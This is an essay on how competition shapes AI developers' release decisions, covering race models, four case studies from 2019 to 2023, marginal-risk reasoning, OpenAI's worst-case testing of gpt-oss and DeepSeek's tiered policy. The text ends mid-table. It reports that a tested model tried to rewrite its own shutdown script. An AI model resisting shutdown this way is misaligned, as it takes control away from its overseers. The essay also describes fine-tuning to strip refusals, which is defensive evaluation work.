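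According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, gain a lot when all are careful, and lose a lot when none are. It also helps if a careful company loses little when others cheat, and a company that cheats gains little. Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small betrayal could change who leads. Repeated dealings make it easier because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete over everything else.

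Askell and colleagues also question whether speed is worth as much as the race models assume. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries conclude that these advantages often outweigh the benefit of being first. Askell and colleagues treat their own analysis as the pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

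Askell and colleagues suggest, among other measures, correcting the belief that companies can safely ignore the risks, working together on safety research, and opening more of AI development to outside oversight. They note that self-regulation in other industries has had uneven results. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice, and experts generally consider it more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator supports the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties. If so, cooperation between AI developers might also need the threat of penalties.

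A little experimental evidence suggests that trust matters. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people in a game where each player repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. Neither the maximum chance of a setback (60% or 90%) nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one.

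This fits Askell and colleagues' view that companies will be careful if they expect others to be, but it is weak evidence about companies. The result about opponents came from an exploratory analysis, after the preregistered predictions had failed. The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safely, the one further behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe option, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, not a disaster that would hurt everyone.

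### Customers, courts and regulators

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that an unsafe drug is expensive for its maker. Regulators can block it, injured patients can sue and doctors can stop prescribing it. Together these pressures raise the minimum level of safety at which a company can profit, which in Polborn's terms makes recklessness a competitive disadvantage.

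*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which one developer sells an AI system to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Bad advice from the system hurts the agency, so a safer system is worth more to it. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits, which is the reverse of a race to the bottom. The developer may still spend too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. The paper covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

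Other industries offer some evidence that companies lose business after accidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes what happened after Boeing's 737 MAX crashes. In 2018 the 737 made up 48% of combined deliveries of the 737 and its Airbus rival, the A320 family. Its share fell to 9% in 2020 and had recovered only to 31% by 2024. Much of the drop occurred because regulators grounded the MAX, and deliveries resumed only in December 2020. But the slow recovery suggests that a safety failure can damage a company for years.

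The same paper cites an estimate that Volkswagen's emissions scandal cut other German carmakers' annual American sales by about a third by damaging their shared reputation. If AI developers also share a reputation, each has a reason to care about its rivals' standards. However, the innocent carmakers lost sales too, so customers who distrust one company don't always switch to a more careful one.

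Gupta (2020) summarised a study of AI adoption in aviation that found preliminary signs of "a gentle race to the top" on safety. But countries have to accept each other's aircraft as safe before they can trade and travel freely, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to meet a high standard. AI developers can sell in most of the world without meeting any similar requirement.

These pressures work best when the person harmed is a customer, can tell that the product was at fault, and can make the company pay. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI meets these conditions. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, many victims will be people who aren't customers, and a large disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, where the victim bears the harm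 and the company may bear none of it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared reports of 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. The disclosures covered only about half of the incidents that the study could match to a company. They record risks to the companies themselves rather than harm to other people. The study does not establish whether the missing incidents cost the companies nothing or whether the companies failed to disclose a real financial risk. If the incidents cost them nothing, investors would have had little reason to demand more caution.

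Customers and courts will therefore probably do more about a model that recommends dangerous doses to a hospital than about a downloadable model that helps someone make a pathogen. The hospital can switch suppliers and sue, whereas the victims of a biological attack never chose the model and may never learn which one the attacker used.

### A remedy for error can make a race worse

Sharing information was the best remedy for honest mistakes. When five developers averaged their estimates, the chance of a harmful release fell from 58% to 1%. But in the two-team race with enmity 1, making both teams' capabilities public raised the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%.

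Developers correct each other's mistakes by sharing what they know about the danger, whereas learning how close their rivals are makes the race worse. Ideally they would share only the evidence of danger, but the same test results also show how capable a rival's model is.

Secrecy has the opposite drawback. It may calm a race, but it also keeps developers from pooling their estimates.

But openness doesn't always make a race worse. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the two-team model, so that the team with the higher score usually wins. Teams cut back on safety when they learn they are close, but can race less hard when they learn they are far apart. If even the smallest lead practically guarantees victory, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, and it is safer for each team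 to know only its own capability. When luck matters more, it is safer for both teams' capabilities to be public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The launch revealed that the race was close, and the Americans hurried. In the late 1950s the US Air Force also believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. More openness might have prevented this second race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

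In newer models, secrecy can also be harmful. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can each hold back as long as the other does. If they can hide new capabilities until deployment, a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. But in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because each company may wait to see the other stop first.

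Gan considers the extreme case in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. As a way to prevent the release of dangerous capabilities, this could be counterproductive, because the published findings might be the ones a cautious developer wants to withhold.

The market for AI models looks less winner-take-all than a race for a single invention, since several companies keep many customers at once. If so, letting developers know about each other's progress will probably do more good than harm. That could change if developers came to believe that a small lead would become permanent, for example because the leader's AI was speeding up its own research.

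Penalties have the opposite weakness to shared evidence. A large enough fine can stop a company that knows its system is dangerous, but a company that sincerely believes its system is safe doesn't expect to pay. The right remedy therefore depends on why a developer is going ahead. One way to find out is to ask whether it would hold back if it could be sure that everyone else would. A developer that is only racing would hold back, but one that has underestimated the danger, or is content with it, would still want to release.

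At least two leading developers have described themselves as racing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so" and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that. Neither man committed his company to anything, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

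## Early cases: GPT-2, image generators and LLaMA (2019–2023)

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Meta each restricted access to a new model, at least partly because they feared public access would cause harm. Each time, the public got that model or a similar one anyway. The companies' next decisions are better evidence of how rivals affect a developer's deployment threshold than an answer to a hypothetical question about a pause. But a developer may loosen its restrictions after a rival's release for other reasons, so the reasons the companies gave matter as well as the dates.

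### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI built it in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and announced in February 2019 that it would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to generate misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI also withheld the training code and data. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to limit who did so first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

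By June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a copy of the largest model. This took about 200 hours of work, €600–800 and free use of Google's specialised chips (Leahy, 2019, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*). Leahy promised to publish the copy on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), records that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

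In August two master's students at Brown University released a full-size copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the computing, which Google provided, was worth about $50,000, and that the students had no previous experience with language models. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. They adapted much of their code from Grover, a similar model whose developers had held back its largest versions. So a cautious developer's partial release helped a less cautious one publish a full model.

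The students reasoned that secrecy offered little protection because an "overwhelming number" of people could make such a copy. This is an early version of the marginal risk argument. They also reasoned that a model of this kind was the best tool for detecting text generated by another.

By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most had not published the full model, but one publication was enough to make such a model available. Discussion had persuaded Leahy but did not change the outcome. Discussion was also hard to organise. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other attempts had got, and the Brown students said they had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers about technical details.

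OpenAI meanwhile published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It called this a staged release, a method developers were still using in 2026. OpenAI believed many other developers could already train a model the size of the May version, and wrote that this "evolving replication landscape" had informed its decision to release it.

The Brown students probably didn't cause the November release. OpenAI had said in August, before they published, that it planned to release the full model within a few months. By November other developers had also published larger models, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan to give the field one complete example of a staged release. It also offered evidence that the last step in that release was small. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared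 with 6.72 for the half-sized version that was already public.

The replications of GPT-2 still weakened the case for delaying its release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did.

OpenAI found little sign of the harm it had feared. It monitored online forums and saw some people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical skill, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed that interest to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. They cautioned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, which showed that this was possible but not that any extremist group had done it.

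Five years later, Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director at the time, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The title of the Brown students' post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", gives this some support. It is harder to judge for the other models Clark mentions, such as Salesforce's CTRL, since companies had plenty of other reasons to build language models in 2019.

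If Clark is right, a developer that announces it has something too dangerous to publish can shorten the time others take to match it. That complicates the earlier suggestion that a developer should announce when it is withholding a system for safety reasons. The announcement gives cautious rivals a reason to hesitate, but it also shows everyone else what to try to build.

The lag would soon have ended anyway. Clark cites a rough estimate that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019, and calculates that by 2024 it would have cost about $250. A developer that relies on the cost of training to keep others from publishing a similar model has to expect that more of them will be able to afford it every year.

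### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI was again the cautious developer in April 2022, when it introduced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It first gave access to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Filters blocked violent, sexual and political images, and users could not make pictures of public figures.

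About 25 outside testers had examined the model first. The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022) reported that harassment and bullying were among their main concerns, and that they advised OpenAI to remove the model's ability to make realistic faces. OpenAI kept that ability, saying it could not otherwise learn to make the feature safe, but told users not to share realistic faces on social media. It lifted that rule in June.

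Google was stricter with Imagen, a comparable system. Google Research released neither the code nor a public demonstration, because of the risk of misuse.

Midjourney was the first rival to open to the public, launching a hosted service in July with fewer restrictions. In August, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of its model, Stable Diffusion, about four and a half months after DALL-E 2 first appeared. Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that the model would run on an ordinary consumer graphics card. The model came with a safety filter, but users could adjust it, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use.

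Stability AI had also planned to proceed in stages, starting with hosted access and a release to researchers. The weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

Emad Mostaque, who led the project, told the Post that restrictions like OpenAI's were a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". Judging by that remark, he seems to have been content with the risk rather than racing reluctantly, which makes Stability AI a free driver in Weitzman's sense.

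On 28 September 2022, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's weights came out, OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL·E. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributed the change to what the company had learned from users about improving its filters and its detection of misuse. It named no competitor, and the timing alone does not show that Stability AI's release caused the decision.

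The dates give OpenAI's account some support. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) shows that the company began inviting a million people from its waitlist in July, a month before anyone could download Stable Diffusion, and it had relaxed its rule on sharing faces before Midjourney opened. But OpenAI still rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces in July and allowed them by late September, again crediting better safety systems. Competition may well have hurried these decisions, but the public record doesn't establish that it did.

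OpenAI's change was also limited, since it kept its filters and monitoring and did not publish DALL-E 2's weights. Google changed even less in the months that followed. When Solaiman surveyed releases in February 2023, Google and its sister company DeepMind still accounted for a larger number of fully closed systems than anyone else. Both cautious developers thus faced the same open rival without lowering their release standards to match it.

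There is better evidence that the more cautious developers influenced the less cautious one. In its document on DALL-E 2's risks, quoted in an AI Incident Database article, OpenAI warned that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". When Stability AI later introduced Stable Diffusion, it credited insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen. OpenAI and Google had withheld those models but published research that helped Stability AI build an open one.

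Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, the Post reported, people had used it to make degrading and violent pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Hosted services had similar problems, and in July a Midjourney user complained of child abuse imagery in the service's shared feed. Midjourney could remove images and add filters, and it had 40 moderators, but Stability AI had no such control over copies running on other people's computers.

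In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse imagery, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,562 realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs of real abuse. Offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company could detect them. DALL-E 2's filters did not prevent this, because anyone they blocked could use an open model instead.

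### LaMDA, ChatGPT and Bard

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. In August 2022 it began letting a limited number of people try a few narrow demonstrations. Google mainly worried that a chatbot would say false or offensive things, a serious problem for a company whose main product is a search engine that people trust.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about eighteen months after Google announced LaMDA. It was a free hosted service, and OpenAI said it wanted user feedback to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. In December, CNBC reported that Google's managers had defended their caution at a staff meeting, saying the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up.

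That position lasted until 6 February 2023, when Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. In March it began admitting the public in the United States and Britain from a waiting list. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented Bard as the next step in the company's own research and did not mention ChatGPT.

In January *The New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to speed up its reviews. Of the four cases, this is the clearest evidence of a developer lowering its deployment threshold because of a rival. However, the evidence comes from a newspaper's account of a company document, and Google never stated the proposal in public.

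Google's behaviour resembles Polborn's model, in which a strict developer loosens its restrictions when a looser rival starts to take the prize. Google loosened its restrictions only partly, releasing Bard first to trial users and then through a waiting list. Its hurry led almost at once to a mistake, a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advertisement for Bard. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

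Until then, Google's decision to hold LaMDA back had at least protected its own users from LaMDA's false answers, regardless of what answers other people got from ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT was a hosted service, its release put pressure on Google without making anything irreversible.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. To prevent misuse, Meta gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, and only for non-commercial research.

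Solaiman had warned in the same month that this kind of restriction is unreliable, because a developer can't stop approved users from sending the weights to others. About a week after Meta's announcement, someone posted a file-sharing download of LLaMA's weights on a public forum. No rival company had built a comparable system or weighed its risks. The least careful person with a copy set the effective threshold, and giving copies to more people could lower it but not raise it.

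In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that criminals might use the leaked model for fraud, malware and harassment. Little serious harm has since been traced to the model. Most of the people who wanted LLaMA seem to have been researchers and hobbyists, like those who imitated GPT-2.

In July 2023, after the first LLaMA leaked, Meta let anyone download Llama 2 rather than keeping the model on its own machines, and it allowed nearly all companies to use it commercially. Meta said it did so because openness encourages innovation and lets more people find and fix a model's faults. It cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA as a sign of demand, but did not give the leak as a reason.

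The leak may have made it easier for Meta to decide to release Llama 2, since a similar model was already in circulation and Meta had seen no disaster, though this is an inference. Llama 2 was also better than the leaked model, so Meta was giving people something more capable than what they already had. Meta still applied some safety standard, because it delayed one of the four sizes, saying it had not had time to test it thoroughly for dangerous behaviour.

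### How well the cases fit the claim

| Restricted model | First comparable public access | Time after announcement | What the restricting developer then did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 (weights) | 6 months | Published the full model | Little misuse, and its own plan |
| DALL-E 2 | Midjourney (hosted), then Stable Diffusion (weights) | 3 months, then 4½ months | Ended the waiting list | Better safety systems |
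| LaMDA | ChatGPT (hosted) | 18 months | Opened Bard | Next step in its research |
| LLaMA | The leaked model itself | 1 week | Published Llama 2 | Benefits of openness |

The true lags were somewhat longer, because each developer had its model for a while before announcing it. For example, OpenAI already had outside testers working on DALL-E 2 in February 2022.

Stable Diffusion best fits the claim that the least cautious developer sets the effective deployment threshold. Determined offenders could use it in place of DALL-E 2, they needed only one such release, and nobody could recall the model. Serious harm followed, and OpenAI and Google could not prevent it by keeping their own release standards.

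The least cautious group decided when the public got GPT-2's capability, but the expected harm did not follow, and the group's judgement of the risk seems to have been closer to the truth than OpenAI's. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, OpenAI may have been an individual developer that wrongly held back a beneficial release. Its caution could still have been reasonable given what it knew in February 2019, since it was delaying the full release by only nine months and could not take the weights back if releasing them proved to be a mistake.

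ChatGPT is a case of competition, in which a rival's release changed a cautious developer's mind but the developer still made its own decision. LLaMA's leak belongs with theft and other unintended releases. Keeping the weights on Meta's own machines might have prevented it, but a better forecast of the danger or an agreement with rivals would not have.

Predictions of harm were often wrong about timing and about who would cause it. Clark admits that OpenAI had imagined what a group as skilled as itself might do with GPT-2, when there were few such groups. Large-scale misuse began only once there were tools that anyone could operate, such as ChatGPT or the simple programs people built around Stable Diffusion. Publishing weights therefore did not immediately make a capability available to people without special skills or resources. In Clark's view, the most disruptive use of language models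 by 2024 was the mass production of low-grade web pages to earn money, which OpenAI had not listed among its predictions.

People had worried for years that fake images would disrupt politics. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told the Post in 2022 that people had so far used deepfakes mainly to make pornography of women without their consent. DALL-E 2's testers had put harassment near the top of their list of risks, so at least one cautious developer had foreseen this harm but could not stop it.

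These four cases are also well known because somebody released something. We wouldn't know about a case in which every developer with a dangerous model kept quiet about it, so we can't use these four to estimate how often restraint fails. Even with GPT-2, most of the groups that could have published a full copy by August 2019 chose not to.

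## Measuring risk against what is already released (2023–2026)

The Brown students who copied GPT-2 defended their release partly by arguing that many other people could have made the same copy. Developers now use a more careful version of this argument. They assess a release's *marginal risk*, which is how much danger it would add beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A model that could help someone build a weapon has a marginal risk close to zero if an equally helpful model is already free to download.

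Measuring a model's risk against what is already released is a sensible way to judge a single release. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for later ones, so one developer's low standard for release can keep affecting what other developers publish.

### The dispute over open models (2023–2024)

Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, would be too risky to publish, at least at first. They accepted that openness had done much more good than harm until then, and thought existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They worried about later models that could help non-experts make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

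Seger and colleagues expected openness to favor defenders less in AI than in ordinary software. The usual case for openness comes from software, where publishing code lets many people find and fix flaws, which tends to help defenders more than attackers. With AI, finding out why a model behaves dangerously takes a lot of time and money, and the fix is often complicated and hard to apply. Meanwhile, attackers can study the weights for weaknesses and train the model to be better at harmful tasks. Seger and colleagues thought developers could provide many of the benefits of openness more safely, for example by giving researchers and auditors special access, and wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

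In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined the evidence on whether open models had made anything worse. They defined marginal risk as the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can public websites. They cited two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Some of the same researchers had recommended considering marginal risk in an earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises.

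Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing any particular misuse, and tried them on two examples:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat | Hackers and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and simpler AI tools exist, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
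| 3. Existing defences without open models | Defenders use similar tools and reward people who report flaws | Online platforms can remove the images |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can now make images of a specific person, and have done so |
| 5. Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use the models too | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
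| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will keep misusing published models whatever later developers do |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. The incomplete studies were not enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

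The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Seger and colleagues were mostly making predictions about future models, while Kapoor and colleagues were judging the evidence about existing ones. They differ more over what to do when there is little evidence. If critics have to show that a release would add risk, most releases will go ahead, because good evidence of harm seldom exists before release, but if developers have to show that it wouldn't, many harmless models will be delayed. Since nobody can recall published weights, it seems reasonable to put the burden on the developer when the possible harm is extreme, and on the critics otherwise.

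The low rating for software flaws may already be out of date. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. That model's weights are not public, but an open model with the same ability would test the assumption in the last row of the table that defenders will keep better access to the best tools. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to repeat the analysis as models improved.

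They also listed their framework's limits. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, it misses dangers that nobody has thought of, and it does not coordinate companies whose decisions affect each other. The lack of coordination mattered a great deal once developers began to compare their models with each other's.

### Small increases that add up

In the second and third steps, Kapoor and colleagues compare the world as it is with a world that has no open models. Developers deciding whether to publish a model usually compare it with the best open models already available. Both comparisons measure marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than their own, but the two can give very different answers.

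Stable Diffusion and its successors, for example, have added a lot of risk compared with a world without open image generators. Once Stable Diffusion is available, though, another open model of the same quality adds little. Its developer can truthfully call its marginal risk low, even though the model is as dangerous as Stable Diffusion.

When the baseline is the latest open model, small increases can also accumulate. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and all developers agree not to publish a model that would raise the existing risk by more than 5%. The first release raises the chance to 1.05%. The next developer starts from there and may raise it to 1.10%. After *n* such releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its starting level.

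| Releases | Chance of a major attack per year | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – |
| 1 | 1.05% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 28% |
| 10 | 1.63% | 63% |
| 15 | 2.08% | 108% |
| 30 | 4.32% | 332% |

After ten releases, the risk has risen by 63%, though nobody has broken the rule. If five developers each publish two models a year, this takes one year. The wording of each developer's policy hasn't changed, but the policy now accepts a higher total risk because each release raises the starting point for the next, and no developer can lower it again.

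This kind of ratchet can happen without a race or a mistake, but mistakes make it worse. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, there was a 58% chance that at least one of five developers would wrongly release a harmful system. Once the most optimistic developer does so, the other four can publish equally harmful systems without making a mistake themselves, if they use the latest open model as their baseline.

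The rule also rewards developers for releasing second. A company that wants to publish a dangerous model can wait until a bolder rival publishes a similar one, after which its own model adds almost no risk. Some safety policies let a developer relax a safeguard once a competitor has released a model without it, and a marginal-risk test can have a similar effect even if the developer's policy has no such clause.

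One solution is for developers to agree on a fixed limit for the total risk. If they capped the chance of a major attack at 1.5% a year, they could make eight releases of this kind, which would bring the chance to 1.48%, but not a ninth. The limit would stop the ratchet, but it would also give each developer a reason to publish early, before the others used up the allowance.

The main objection is that a fixed limit ignores what bad actors can already get. Suppose one developer breaks the agreement and makes the ninth release, raising the risk to 1.55%. Everyone else must now stop publishing, even if their models are weaker than those already available and would add no danger. A limit on what each model can do has the same problem. If a model that gives amateurs real help with biological weapons is already on the internet, refusing to publish a second one does little to stop an attacker,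 who can download the first. But it hurts researchers who want to study the second model, and hospitals or banks that want to run it on their own machines to keep their data confidential.

This objection holds for developers who follow, but it gives no reason to let a developer go first. It also holds only if the new model is no more useful to an attacker than the one already released, and only for harms that depend on whether a capability is available at all, not for harms that grow with each deployment.

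A developer could therefore use both tests, asking whether its model would add to the existing risk and whether the capability is too dangerous for anyone to publish. The second test matters most for a model that is ahead of the others, because its release would create a new baseline.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of test in August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. It had first studied how dangerous malicious users could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that recent developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Refusal rates reveal little about the risk of an open model, because users can remove its refusals.

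The researchers at OpenAI therefore modified the model as an attacker might. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified models.

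According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The second question is about marginal risk, while the first sets an absolute limit on capability, although High is itself defined relative to the help people can already get.

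For comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. They also tested three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Similar or slightly better on three tests, clearly better on one |
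| Biology, four tests from the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | No comparison |

The extra training substantially improved the model's performance in biology. Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer, and its refusal rate could be brought close to zero without making it less capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference, mostly because the model had general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and stopping too soon. Neither the model nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

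OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, another open model already did as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that their findings had contributed to the decision to release the model.

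This is much better evidence than refusal rates, but it has weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues describe. An attacker with better data or tools might get more out of the model than they did. Their tests mostly measured harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack. They also gave the extra training only to their own model, gpt-oss, so they compared its most dangerous version with the other open models as released. This should have made gpt-oss look riskier, which supports the finding that its marginal risk was small.

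Small increases were also hard to measure. Some of the results had a margin of error of several percentage points, so a developer using tests like these could easily miss a 5% increase in risk, even if it knew how to convert test scores into risk. If every developer releases a model when the added risk is too small to detect, the total risk from released models can grow without anybody noticing.

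Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any one of them being a clear leap. Their own release shows how this could start. Both the altered model and the version OpenAI published beat the other open models on one of the biology tests. A developer that repeats the comparison today has to include gpt-oss in the baseline.

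Since gpt-oss passed both tests, we can't tell from its release which one OpenAI would follow if the results conflicted. If a model reached High after several open models had already done so, it would pass the marginal test but fail the absolute one. Such a case may arise soon. OpenAI was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology when it published gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

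### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to use, combined the two tests more formally. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. The company reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, but for the first time it described when it would not.

It is unclear whether the policy still stands. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from a Shanghai news site, noted on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. The report relied on copies that readers had saved and gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published a day later, treated the policy as current and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have dropped the policy or may be revising the text.

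The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people or important decision-makers
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

For each of these, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It approves hosted access and open weights separately. Before publishing weights, it tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service.

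A recent evaluation shows why these tests are necessary. DeepSeek asked Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, to examine one of its models. ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia's tests the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with DeepSeek's filters and 40% of the time without them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek makes this comparison separately for each kind of risk and ignores the model's overall ranking. A model could be unremarkable overall but the best in the world at hacking.

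| Tier | How the model compares in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
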